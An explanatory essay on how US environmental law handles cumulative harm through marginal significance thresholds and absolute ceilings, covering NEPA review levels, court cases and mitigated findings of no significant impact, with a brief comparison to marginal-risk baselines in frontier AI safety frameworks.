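# Significance thresholds and cumulative effects in environmental law, and what they teach about marginal AI risk criteria

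## Small harms that add up, and two ways to judge them

In environmental law, a cumulative effect is the effect of an action added to those of other past, present and foreseeable actions. One housing estate on a river bank changes the river very little. Forty estates, a few farms and a new road can leave it without fish, even though officials had sound reasons to approve each one. Lawmakers have written rules for this kind of harm since about 1970, when the United States adopted a general statute on environmental study and the modern Clean Air Act. Most of those rules rest on a choice between judging a project by what it adds and judging the condition of the river, air or forest with everything counted.

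The legal scholar Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, lists five features that make cumulative harm hard to govern. Many people cause it, their activities have little in common, the science is complex, the effects build up over long periods, and several bodies of law each cover one part of the problem.

### Kahn's railway and Odum's marshes

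The economist Alfred Kahn gave the problem its best-known name in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the home of Cornell University, where he taught. The train ran all year and in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people who could drive, fly or take a bus often did. The railway closed the line in May 1959 because it brought in too little revenue, to the dismay of its passengers, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. Each traveller had decided about only one trip at a time, but together their choices led the company to end the service more or less for good.

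Kahn argued that when a hundred customers each choose some option, and the market turns their choices into one large outcome, the same hundred would not necessarily have voted for that outcome if asked. He also proposed a test for the loss of Ithaca's train service, which was to ask how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep it. By his test, the closure was a market failure if the pledges came to more than people actually spent on the train. Kahn was sure that they would have, but he reported trying the experiment only on himself.

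Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the argument to ecology. He reports that the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970 through the conversion of hundreds of small tracts, though nobody planned the loss. The Florida Everglades dried out in the same way, one drainage canal, road, well and retirement village at a time, and the air of the Los Angeles basin grew worse in the 1940s and 1950s with each extra factory and family car. Odum's two-page article cites only Kahn and gives no source for the marsh figure, and his belief that the public would have chosen preservation is a guess, but the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on either claim.

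Odum's cases are harder than Kahn's in one respect. The people of Ithaca lost a train that they themselves had stopped taking, but an owner who fills an acre of marsh gains a building plot, while the loss of fish nursery and flood protection falls mostly on other people. That owner has reason to go ahead even knowing the cumulative harm. Odum wanted federal agencies to make stronger decisions but did not expect them to. He thought that red tape slowed the agencies, which left matters to lower levels by default, and that politicians would always find it easier to rule on a single tract of land than to plan a region.

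### Absolute and marginal criteria

An absolute criterion tests whether the total harm or risk from all sources is acceptable. A marginal criterion tests whether the harm or risk that one project or product adds to a baseline is acceptable. The baseline is the state of the world from which officials measure the addition.

A significance threshold applies to the effect a single project adds, and projects below it escape fuller review or control. A ceiling applies to the total effect, which no combination of projects may raise above that level. People call both "limits" in everyday speech, which makes it easy to miss that a regulator can strictly enforce a threshold for years without having a ceiling.

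### Six projects under a limit of 100

Suppose a valley has a limit of 100 units for some pollutant and a present level of 90. Officials treat any project that adds less than 2 units as insignificant. Six factories apply, one a year, and all are approved because each would add only 1.9 units. The fifth factory brings the level to 99.5, and the sixth brings it to 101.4, which is over the limit even though nobody broke a rule or made an arithmetic mistake.

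The obvious fix is a lower threshold. The valley has room for 10 more units, so the number of projects needed to fill that room is 10 divided by what each one adds.

| Threshold | Each project adds | Project that breaks the limit | Level after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 6th | 101.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 12th | 100.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 26th | 100.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 112th | 100.08 |

Any threshold above zero leads to the same result if projects keep coming. A lower threshold may still be worthwhile for the delay. At one project a year, the valley has 25 years under the threshold in the third row. But a lower threshold also sends many more small projects into full review and gives developers more reason to split a large one. Under the original rule, a factory that would add 3.8 units could apply as two factories of 1.9. A percentage threshold has another problem, which is that it loosens as conditions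 worsen. Two per cent of 90 is 1.8, and two per cent of 100 is 2.

The example leaves out two things that matter in practice. Old sources close, and a marginal test does no harm in a valley where one factory shuts for every one that opens. But effects also do not always add up linearly. Nelson points to feedbacks and nonlinear responses in natural systems, so the last 1.9 units may do far more damage than the first 1.9.

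The baseline also moves, because after each approval the new, dirtier level becomes normal for the valley. The next applicant's 1.9 then looks as small against 99.5 as it did against 90. People adjust in much the same way, since younger generations never knew the earlier conditions and older people forget them. Researchers call this shifting baseline syndrome, and Nelson cites evidence of it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. In a companion chapter, *Conceptualization*, Nelson (2025) argues that deciding what matters case by case encourages this drift. She would have the law specify beforehand the conditions beyond which any further change is unacceptable, in effect a ceiling.

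A ceiling needs a rule for dividing up the total it allows. If the valley's officials applied only the limit of 100, they would approve the first five factories and refuse an identical sixth because it applied last. Had they known that six were coming, they could have offered each about 1.66 units.

A marginal test needs a running total that includes the projects that passed as insignificant, a ceiling to compare with that total, and an authority that is responsible for both and can refuse a project or order cuts. The running total is hard to keep. According to Nelson, agencies of the same government may collect data in incompatible forms and be unable to obtain data held by private firms, and sometimes no single institution has the mandate to assemble all the data. Monitoring many small sources also costs more than monitoring a few large ones, and people resist it because they consider their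 own share negligible. The total is also uninformative without the ceiling. Nelson gives the example that drawing the same volume of water could be trivial in a large river system and catastrophic in a small desert stream.

### Ambient standards and attainment

American air quality law has all three parts. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS), which limit the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air, whatever its sources. They cover six pollutants: ozone, particulate matter, carbon monoxide, lead, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. In the valley, the ambient standard would be the 100.

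The Act requires the primary standards to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001) the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets them. States can consider costs later, when they work out how to comply. Setting a standard is still partly a value judgement, because researchers have not found a level of ozone below which everyone is certainly safe. As Nelson argues more generally, science can help people decide how safe is safe enough, but it cannot settle the question alone.

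Each standard has a concentration, an averaging time and a counting rule. The ozone standard EPA adopted in 2015 is 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. To see whether a place meets it, officials take each day's highest eight-hour average at a monitor, find the fourth-highest of those values for each year, and average the three most recent yearly figures. It therefore takes a run of bad summers, rather than one smoggy afternoon, to put a city over the limit.

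An area that meets the standard is in attainment, and one that does not is in nonattainment. Because the nonattainment label applies to the area rather than to any factory in it, the state must write an implementation plan that divides the necessary cuts among power stations, vehicles, refineries and other sources. In a nonattainment area, a large new plant generally has to secure an offset, a cut in emissions elsewhere, before it may add its own. In an attainment area, the law caps the rise in pollution above the local baseline at an amount called an increment, so that clean air does not deteriorate to the national limit.

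A place can still fail a standard for decades. The Los Angeles basin has much cleaner air than it had in 1970 but remains far from meeting the ozone standard. The absolute criterion has not solved the problem, but it has kept the area's failure on record, with legal duties attached, through many years when a purely marginal test would have shown nothing wrong.

### Laws that require study and laws that set limits

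Ambient standards belong to substantive law, which limits results. Procedural law sets the steps officials must take before deciding but leaves the decision to them. The leading procedural statute is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their actions before they decide. For major actions with significant effects, they must prepare a full environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court held in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989) that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions, but that an agency that has done its study properly may still make an unwise one.

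The Tellico Dam in Tennessee was subject to both kinds of law. In 1972 a court halted construction because the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development agency building the dam, had not produced an adequate impact statement. The agency produced one, and the court let work resume in late 1973, so the duty to study delayed the project by less than two years. By the time work resumed, a biologist had found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from jeopardising the survival of a protected species, and in Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill (1978) the Supreme Court held that the nearly finished dam could not go ahead. This limit blocked the dam until the following year, when Congress passed an exemption and the agency filled the reservoir.

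Under a procedural law, a diligent official can write "101.4" in the report, publish it and approve the valley's sixth factory. The study may still help, because it gives opponents evidence and grounds to sue, and agencies sometimes change a plan once they have had to describe it in public. But it mainly affects people whom the information can persuade or embarrass, and Odum's marsh owner may not be one of them. Under a substantive law with a ceiling of 100, the official has to refuse the factory or find 1.4 units of cuts somewhere.

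The kind of law also determines how much a project avoids by falling below a significance threshold. Under NEPA, the project avoids the full study. Where the law limits pollution, the same sort of threshold can exempt a project from the limit.

### Why regulators use both

Regulators still use marginal tests for practical reasons. An engineer can calculate a planned factory's emissions from its design and fuel and model where they will travel, often before anyone has a reliable figure for the pollution already in the air. Those emissions can be traced to one applicant, who can fit a filter or accept a permit condition, and a court can check the calculation. Marginal tests also fit a common idea of fairness, that the owner of a small plant should be responsible only for what that plant emits.

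The harm people suffer, though, depends on the total. A child with asthma breathes the whole concentration of pollution, whichever chimneys it came from, and a lake turns green because of all the nutrients that reach it. Even with marginal findings on every source, a regulator may be unable to tell a resident whether the air is fit to breathe. The total alone would answer that question, but it would give the regulator no basis for telling any particular plant what to do.

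AI developers now face the same choice. Many developers of the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and they increasingly judge a new model by the risk it adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers measure this against different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Comparison appeals for a familiar reason, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison can still be meaningful. The paper counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025, at least six of which referred in some way to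 risk relative to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, warns of the equally familiar danger that if the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new one can look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. US aviation uses a fixed limit instead. Ziosi and colleagues note that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and a manufacturer is held to that limit even if its rivals' aircraft are less safe.

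## How US agencies decide whether a project's effects are significant

NEPA requires a full impact statement only for major federal actions "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", and Congress has never defined "significantly". The agency that wants to build, fund or permit the project decides whether its effects are significant, which largely determines how much study the project gets. A court may review that decision afterwards.

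### From exclusion to full statement

A federal official considering a proposal, such as a permit for a pipeline across public land, first checks whether it fits a categorical exclusion. These exclusions cover types of actions that the agency has already decided do not normally have significant effects. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, has exclusions for building nesting platforms for wild birds and putting up snow fences. An excluded action can go ahead with little or no further study unless the official finds extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare species on the site.

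If no exclusion fits, the agency considers the project's likely effects. If they are plainly significant, it starts an environmental impact statement. If it expects no significant effects, or does not know, it prepares a shorter study called an environmental assessment. The assessment can end in a finding of no significant impact, which gives the agency's reasons, and the project then proceeds. If the agency instead concludes that the effects may be significant, it must write the full statement. It announces its intention, publishes a draft, invites and answers public comments, and issues a final version before deciding on the project.

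Most agencies count only their impact statements, so the share of reviews at each level has to be estimated. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimated that categorical exclusions make up about 95 per cent of reviews, assessments under 5 per cent and impact statements under 1 per cent. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reports those estimates and also shows how much agencies differ. The Energy Department used exclusions for 95 per cent of the 9,060 actions it reviewed between 2008 and 2012, while the Forest Service used them for 78 per cent of 14,574. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental organisation, analysed the largest public collection of NEPA documents and found that agencies had used exclusions for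 91 per cent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews.

The times and costs below come from GAO's report and from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

| Level of review | Estimated share | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 95% | 1 to 2 days at the Energy Department; 177 days on average at the Forest Service (2012) | No figures, but generally much less than an assessment |
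| Environmental assessment | Under 5% | 9.6 months on average at the Transportation Department (2021–2023); about 18 months at the Forest Service (2012) | Median $65,000 in contractor fees at the Energy Department (2003–2012) |
| Environmental impact statement | Under 1% | Median 2.2 years across government (2024) | Median $1.4 million in contractor fees at the Energy Department (2003–2012) |

These figures are rough. The contractor fees leave out the department's staff time, and a few huge projects pull the average fee for an impact statement up to $6.6 million. The Transportation Department's average covers only assessments it began and finished within three years, which favours quick ones. Impact statements have become faster since 2019, when the median was 3.6 years, but the time is counted only from when an agency announces the study, and officials told GAO they often do a great deal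 of work before then.

### A jail in lower Manhattan

In *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, made an early and influential attempt to define "significantly". The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, was building a detention centre for about 449 people in lower Manhattan, close to Chinatown and two blocks of co-operative flats, and had decided that it needed no impact statement. The court had already rejected the agency's first explanation, a short memorandum on matters such as utilities and rubbish collection. The agency then produced a 25-page assessment that reached the same conclusion.

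The court reasoned that almost every major federal action does some harm, so Congress must have meant something more by adding "significantly". It told agencies to consider at least two factors: how far the action's adverse effects would exceed those of existing uses in the area, and the absolute quantity of those effects, including the cumulative harm from adding them to conditions that were already bad. Under the first factor, one more highway in a district full of roads is less serious than a highway through a roadless park. But the court also warned that one more factory in an industrial area might be "the straw that breaks the back of the environmental camel".

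The first factor is a marginal test that compares a project's effects with those of the existing neighbourhood. In the valley with a limit of 100 units, the sixth factory would do well on this test because the valley would already be full of factories. The second factor considers the total, so an official who applied it honestly would have to take the 101.4 units into account. It is still weaker than a true absolute criterion because the court did not say what total would be too high.

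In the Manhattan case, both factors suggested that the effects were not significant. A larger jail with about 1,200 prisoners already stood within two or three blocks of the flats, and the city's zoning allowed prisons there. The new jail's effects looked small, with one daily van trip to outlying courts, four truck deliveries and about 130 visitors. The judges nevertheless sent the case back because the agency had made no finding on whether the jail would increase crime nearby. They also ruled that agencies must notify the public and accept evidence before deciding that an action is not significant. The jail opened in 1975.

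Chief Judge Henry Friendly dissented. "Significant", he wrote, can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous", and he thought Congress had meant something near the bottom of that range. In his view, an agency should write an impact statement whenever significant harm was fairly arguable, and should be able to dismiss truly minor projects with little paperwork. He thought the majority's approach turned the preliminary decision into a "mini-impact statement", and he worried that agencies might use it instead of a full one in doubtful cases. The majority replied that "arguably significant" was no clearer than "significant", and expected agencies in doubt to write the full statement rather than risk a lawsuit.

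Friendly's worry has held up better than the majority's expectation. Assessments now far outnumber impact statements, and some take as long as an impact statement is supposed to take. The counts alone don't show how many of those assessments covered projects that Friendly would have sent to full review.

### Context, intensity and the ten factors

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued binding regulations for all federal agencies. They replaced 1973 guidelines that some agencies and courts had treated as advisory, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *New Rules for the NEPA Process* (1979). The regulations' definition of "significantly", which the government was still publishing decades later in the Council's *Significantly* (2015), required agencies to consider both context and intensity.

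Context meant the setting in which an agency judged a project's effects. For a project on a particular site, that was usually the locality rather than the whole world. The choice of setting matters for small harms because almost any project looks negligible when compared with a large enough area. An acre of filled marsh is a tiny share of the Connecticut coast but may be most of the marsh on one creek.

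Intensity meant how severe the effects were, and the Council listed ten things to consider:

- whether the effects were beneficial as well as adverse, since an action could be significant even if its benefits outweighed its harms
- the effect on public health or safety
- unique features of the area, such as wetlands, parkland or prime farmland
- how controversial the effects were likely to be
- how uncertain the effects were, or whether they involved unknown risks
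- whether the action might set a precedent for later actions with significant effects
- whether it was related to other actions that were insignificant one by one but significant together
- harm to historic places or to important scientific and cultural resources
- harm to an endangered or threatened species or its critical habitat
- whether the action threatened to break an environmental law

The Council gave no weights or numbers, so two careful officials could apply the list and disagree. Still, several items on it go beyond a plain marginal test. The item on related actions barred an agency from avoiding significance by calling an action temporary or "by breaking it down into small component parts". That rule would cover the developer in the valley who applied for one factory of 3.8 units as two of 1.9. It is less clear that it would cover two unconnected owners with 1.9 units each, since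 that depends on what counts as "related". The last item concerned limits set by other laws. If the sixth factory threatened to push the valley past a legal limit of 100, that was itself a reason to find its effects significant, however small its own share.

### Why agencies have reason to find no significance

NEPA is a procedural law, so a finding of significance does not forbid a project. It does make the project slower and more expensive. The Energy Department's median fee for an impact statement was more than twenty times its median fee for an assessment. An agency that wants a project to go ahead therefore has an incentive to find no significant effects, and it can sometimes justify that finding by promising to reduce the harm. Friendly argued that courts should give less weight to the views of agencies like the one building the jail, because a narrow reading of "significant" saved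 them work.

The main check on agencies is the risk of a lawsuit, but that risk is modest. Opponents filed 94 NEPA cases in 2011, when the Energy Department and the Forest Service alone would have carried out several thousand reviews. GAO found that the government wins most NEPA cases. A single defeat can still have serious consequences if it stops a large project or affects many decisions at once. Agencies therefore have reason to take care over big, conspicuous projects and much less reason to worry about small ones.

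The high rate of exclusions does not prove that agencies abuse them. Many cover office administration, research grants or work such as repainting a building. Zapatka and Landau also found that solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to go through an assessment or a full statement, which is how the system should work. But Zapatka and Landau point out that a count of exclusions does not show whether each one was justified, and they warn that an agency that uses an exclusion mainly to save time risks lawsuits and more harm than it expected.

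Missing records may matter more for cumulative harm than any single bad finding, because nobody can add up the effects without them. GAO found in 2014 that many agencies did not routinely track even the number of their assessments and exclusions. In the collection that Zapatka and Landau used, those records are substantially complete for only the Energy Department and the Bureau of Land Management. Coverage is thin for the Army Corps of Engineers, which handles projects affecting wetlands, the kind of land that Odum saw being lost in small tracts.

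### The end of the national rules

The 1978 definition lasted until 2020, when the first Trump administration replaced the ten factors with a shorter test. Agencies were to consider the affected environment and the degree of the effects. Degree covered short- and long-term effects, benefits and harms, public health and safety, and violations of environmental law. The new test left out controversy, uncertainty, precedent and the rule about small component parts. The Biden administration brought back context and intensity in 2024.

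Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. It wrote the three levels of review into the statute and required full impact statements only for actions with a "reasonably foreseeable" significant effect, but it did not define "significant". It also limited assessments to one year and 75 pages, and impact statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Some actions now fall outside NEPA, including those with so little federal money or involvement that the agency cannot control the outcome. Zapatka and Landau found that the average length of energy-related impact statements fell from 317 to 269 pages after the change, although 35 per cent still exceeded 300.

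Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration called the Council's power to define significance into question in November 2024. The agencies had applied a categorical exclusion to a plan for sightseeing flights over four national parks near San Francisco because the plan would keep the number of flights roughly the same. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agencies could not use the existing flights as the baseline, since the government had allowed them only on an interim basis until it wrote the plan. Two of the three judges also declared that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, a point neither side had raised. When the full court declined to rehear the case in January 2025, most of its judges joined a statement that the panel had not needed to decide whether the Council had that authority.

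On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Carter's 1977 order telling the Council to issue regulations. A federal judge in North Dakota struck down the 2024 version of the regulations on 3 February. On 25 February, the Council published a rule removing all its NEPA regulations. The rule took effect in April, and the Council made it final on 8 January 2026.

Each agency now works from the statute and its own procedures. More than a dozen departments and agencies had issued new or revised procedures by January 2026. The Council on Environmental Quality had advised them to start from its 2020 rule, and many of them followed it, replacing the ten factors with the affected environment and the degree of the effects. The Council's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* offers model wording that no agency has to adopt. The Energy Department has kept the discretion to depart from its own procedures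 case by case (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2025). In September 2025, the Council also advised agencies that they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand" (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*). It based that advice on Seven County, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices.

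### The case for removal and the case against

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) is mostly an argument about the Council's own powers. Under NEPA the Council advises the President and consults with agencies. The Council said that its authority to bind agencies came from Carter's order, so it had to withdraw the rules once that order was revoked. It added that Congress had known of this weakness since at least 1989, when the Council's chairman asked senators for a clear statutory power, and had amended NEPA in 2023 without granting one. Supporters also said that agencies could fit their procedures to their own programmes, and that opponents of development had used NEPA to delay useful infrastructure.

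Critics replied that Congress had accepted the rules by referring to them in some thirty statutes, and that the Supreme Court in 2004 had described the Council as having authority to issue them. They also expected more confusion and litigation. States had built their own reviews around the national rules, and tribes relied on them when dealing with federal agencies. The Council called these harms speculative, because agencies still had their own procedures, and said it could not have kept the rules anyway.

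The legal argument for removal is serious, since the Council's own chairman had told senators in 1989 that rules resting on an executive order were open to challenge. But it does not resolve the practical objections. The Council said it was not reconsidering the substance of its earlier rules, so it never had to explain why agencies would judge significance better without a common definition. The objection about inconsistency is also stronger for "significant" than for much of the rest of NEPA. In 2023 Congress put the levels of review, deadlines and page limits into the statute, so those still apply to every agency, but it left the meaning of "significant" to the regulations. Two agencies can now apply different tests to similar projects on the same river.

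## Promised mitigation as a way to stay below the threshold

An agency that predicts a significant effect can still avoid writing a full impact statement. It adds measures to reduce the harm, such as a filter, a fence or a ban on night work, and concludes that the remaining harm is not significant. Officials call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact, or mitigated FONSI. Mitigation can mean avoiding a harm, limiting it, repairing the damage later or compensating for it elsewhere.

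Suppose a factory would add 4 units of pollution in the valley with a limit of 100 units and a threshold of 2. Its owner promises a filter that should remove 55 per cent of the pollution, leaving 1.8 units, and the officials skip the full review. If the filter removes only 40 per cent, the factory adds 2.4 units and should have had that review, but nobody will know unless someone measures. The threshold gives owners no reason to buy a better filter than they need to stay below it, so mitigated projects will tend to end up just below it, where a small shortfall in the filter's performance puts them over.

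Agencies came to rely on this route as full statements became rarer. They issued about 2,000 draft and final impact statements in 1973 but only 608 in 1995, and by 1993 they were preparing some 50,000 assessments a year. The lawyer Rawlins reports these figures in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* (2007) and argues that a long assessment with a mitigated finding had become agencies' main way of analysing projects under NEPA. In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, Michael Gerrard, another environmental lawyer, compares the mitigated finding to a plea bargain because it lets most projects through without overloading the system.

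### Cabinet Mountains and Methow Valley

The Council on Environmental Quality opposed the practice at first. In 1981 it advised agencies that a project with significant effects still needed an impact statement, even if mitigation was possible.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view the next year, in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982). The Forest Service had approved exploratory drilling for minerals in a Montana wilderness with threatened grizzly bears, and had imposed measures that the Fish and Wildlife Service recommended to protect the bears. The court held that the remaining impact was not significant, so the Forest Service did not need an impact statement. The threshold therefore applied to the project as the agency approved it, with the measures included. The facts favoured the government, since the Forest Service managed the land and had made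 the measures part of its approval.

Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service had written a full impact statement that discussed ways to protect the valley's air and a herd of migrating mule deer, but it had no finished plan for doing so. An appeals court ruled that it needed one, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Court held that NEPA requires an agency to discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge a project's effects, but not to complete a mitigation plan or carry one out. Much of the harm would have occurred outside the forest, where only the state and county could act. California's own environmental review law is stricter. It requires public agencies to mitigate or avoid significant effects whenever feasible, as *Perspectives on NEPA* explains.

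Under NEPA, a federal agency may approve a project without mitigation after completing a full impact statement. In a mitigated finding, the promised measures are the only reason the agency did not write that statement. Promised mitigation therefore matters more in the finding, which is shorter and usually gets less scrutiny.

### The Longhorn pipeline

Exxon built a crude oil pipeline across Texas in 1949 and 1950 and stopped using it in 1995. Longhorn Partners bought it in 1997, planning to reverse the flow, extend the line to about 700 miles and pump petrol, diesel and jet fuel to El Paso for another 50 years. The old pipe had a history of leaks and an unreliable type of welded seam, and Exxon had laid it when standards required only a foot of soil cover. The line also crossed the Edwards Aquifer, which feeds Barton Springs in Austin. Opponents sued under NEPA in 1998, and the settlement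 the next year required an environmental assessment, led by the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal Office of Pipeline Safety.

The two agencies concluded that the pipeline would have no significant impact if Longhorn carried out 40 measures. These covered testing and repairs, leak detection, more frequent patrols, replacement water supplies in case of a spill, and a captive breeding programme for an endangered salamander. Longhorn and the government negotiated the list in private, through 21 versions.

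The agencies predicted 0.00007 leaks per mile per year with the measures in place. That looks negligible, but over 700 miles and 50 years it comes to about two and a half leaks. They also gave separate odds for several kinds of harm over the life of the project:

| Harm, at least once | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Contamination of a recreational stream | 8% |
| Contamination of a wetland | 5% |
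| Injury from a flash fire | 2.3% |
| Death from a flash fire | 0.5% |
| Contamination of a public drinking water supply | 0.3% |

Rawlins combined these odds, which the agencies had not done, and put the chance of at least one of the five harms at 15.3 per cent, or 18.3 per cent with damage to prime farmland included. The 15.3 per cent is correct if the harms are independent, but a single bad spill could cause several of them, so the chance could be as low as 8 per cent. All these figures rest on very little data. The method the engineers considered most realistic matched leak rates to risk scores along a curve through three points, one from a real pipeline and two that were guesses about the best and worst pipelines possible. In an appendix, the agencies conceded that such calculations were not the main basis for their findings.

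The Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Pipeline Safety could not agree on whether to require a full environmental impact statement, so they asked the Council on Environmental Quality. Its chair recommended a finding of no significant impact, and the agencies issued one on 3 November 2000, the Friday before the presidential election. The district judge who reviewed the finding wrote that politics had added "a certain stench". He thought it would have been reasonable to make Longhorn replace the old pipe in populated areas and near drinking water, but he upheld the finding because the law required him to defer to the agencies. The appeals court affirmed in 2003, reasoning that any finding about significance involves some subjective judgement.

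Longhorn did the preliminary work between 2001 and 2004 and opened the line in January 2005. Magellan, which bought it in 2009, continued the yearly reviews that the mitigation plan requires. Magellan's *2023 Annual System Integrity Plan Self-Audit Report* (2024), by outside consultants, records two minor releases in 2014 from valves with a faulty coating and a 2023 accident in which a contractor's excavator left a 27-inch scrape on one of the pipes after workers failed to follow the safety procedure. Feng, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) found in *2023 Operational Reliability Assessment of the Longhorn Pipeline System* that Magellan had met its patrol targets except during some bad weather. A 2023 survey found 49 areas where protection against corrosion fell short of the standard, and a follow-up survey in 2024 found that all of them met it.

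Magellan paid for both reviews, and each concentrates on a single year, so they are not a full record of spills. They show that someone was still checking on the promises two decades later, but they can't show whether the original prediction was right. At the predicted rate the line would leak about once in 20 years, so even 20 years without a leak would prove little. The eastern two-thirds of the line also went back to carrying crude oil in 2013, which ended the test of running petrol through the old pipe for 50 years.

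### What makes a promise enforceable

Longhorn's promises had unusually strong backing. They came out of a lawsuit, a federal regulator kept its authority over the pipeline, and the company had to publish any proposed change to the mitigation plan and send it to the mayors of Houston, Austin and El Paso.

A company's promise in an assessment is not binding by itself, but an agency can make it binding by writing the measure into a permit, licence or grant. A company that breaks the promise then risks losing the approval or the money. The Council on Environmental Quality recommended this in *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011), the guidance in which it formally accepted mitigated findings. It also told agencies not to rely on measures they had no legal power to require, and to set a checkable goal for each measure. For example, a requirement to have 400 living trees on the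 riverbank after five years is easier to enforce than a requirement to "plant trees along the river".

Funding matters most when the agency itself has to do the work, because it cannot promise money from future budgets. The Council advised that an agency could generally go ahead despite a possible shortfall if it had disclosed the shortfall and assessed its effects, unless another law required the mitigation or a mitigated finding depended on it.

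Monitoring has to cover both whether a measure was carried out and whether it worked. An inspector can see in an afternoon that a company has built a wildlife fence, but it may take years of counting animals to learn whether the fence keeps them off the road.

Opponents can sue over the finding itself, usually by arguing that the agency had no good reason to expect the measures to work. Suing later over a broken promise is harder. In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can order an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. It also held that the Bureau of Land Management did not have to update its NEPA study of a land use plan it had already approved. Rawlins warns that an agency may lose its authority over a project after approving it. In 2011 the Council accepted that failed mitigation "calls into question the basis for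 the FONSI", but it did not require agencies to restart the review. It only suggested that they consider further study if the project still needed a federal decision.

### How often agencies and companies keep their promises

Karkkainen's *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002) pointed out that NEPA does not require agencies to monitor a project after they approve it, so the public does not learn its actual effects and has no assurance that they stay below the threshold. At one of the regional NEPA meetings that the Council cited in its 2011 guidance, several panellists reported that agencies rarely identified who was responsible for monitoring mitigation or held them to account. They added that the lack of monitoring made it harder to deal with the cumulative effects of projects approved through assessments. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) also complained that agencies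 and companies did not always carry out their mitigation plans and that people often could not find out whether the measures had worked.

Those are complaints, but better numbers exist for wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill marshes and often requires the permit holder to restore or create others. In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that permits issued from 1993 to 2000 had allowed about 24,000 acres to be filled and required about 42,000 acres in return. The permits promised a net gain, but the committee concluded that the programme was not preserving what wetlands do, such as storing floodwater, and that the Corps's data could not show how much of the promised work had happened. GAO examined 152 of these permits in 2005. Of the 89 that required monitoring reports, only 21 had files showing that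 the Corps had received any.

The result for wetland permits may not carry over exactly to mitigated findings. But the permits had legally binding conditions and a single agency in charge, so promises with weaker backing are unlikely to have done better. Some federal sites do track their mitigation commitments. The Energy Department publishes a yearly report on those at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and an official who reviewed the 2013 draft proposed using every entry to explain whether the measure was working and whether to continue it (Department of Energy, 2014).

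Most agencies lack even a count of their mitigated findings. GAO found in 2014 that many agencies did not count their environmental assessments. Without that count, an agency cannot easily work out how many assessments depended on promised mitigation, let alone how many promises failed.

### The argument for mitigated findings

Karkkainen also makes the best case for the practice. An impact statement is slow and expensive, so it works as a "penalty default", a result unpleasant enough that agencies and companies reduce the harm from their projects to avoid it. Under Methow Valley, NEPA does not itself require them to reduce that harm, which makes the indirect incentive more valuable.

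In the Longhorn case, the agencies argued that companies often offer more mitigation to avoid a full statement than an agency could require after writing one. Rawlins calls this conjecture and objects that a full statement would have publicly compared the old pipe with new pipe, an option the assessment considered only briefly. The agencies' claim is plausible, since a full statement could have ended in approval with fewer than 40 measures, but nobody can test it because nobody knows what Longhorn would have accepted. More generally, the incentive's best results may go unrecorded because, as *Mitigation & NEPA* points out, planners often build mitigation into a proposal from the start, which makes its influence on the final decision hard to see.

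The incentive is also narrow. Gerrard describes a "tourniquet effect", in which a developer finds the one or two harms that would trigger a full impact statement and mitigates only those. The developer gains nothing under NEPA by reducing the smaller harms, which are the ones that accumulate. The incentive should also weaken as impact statements become quicker and shorter.

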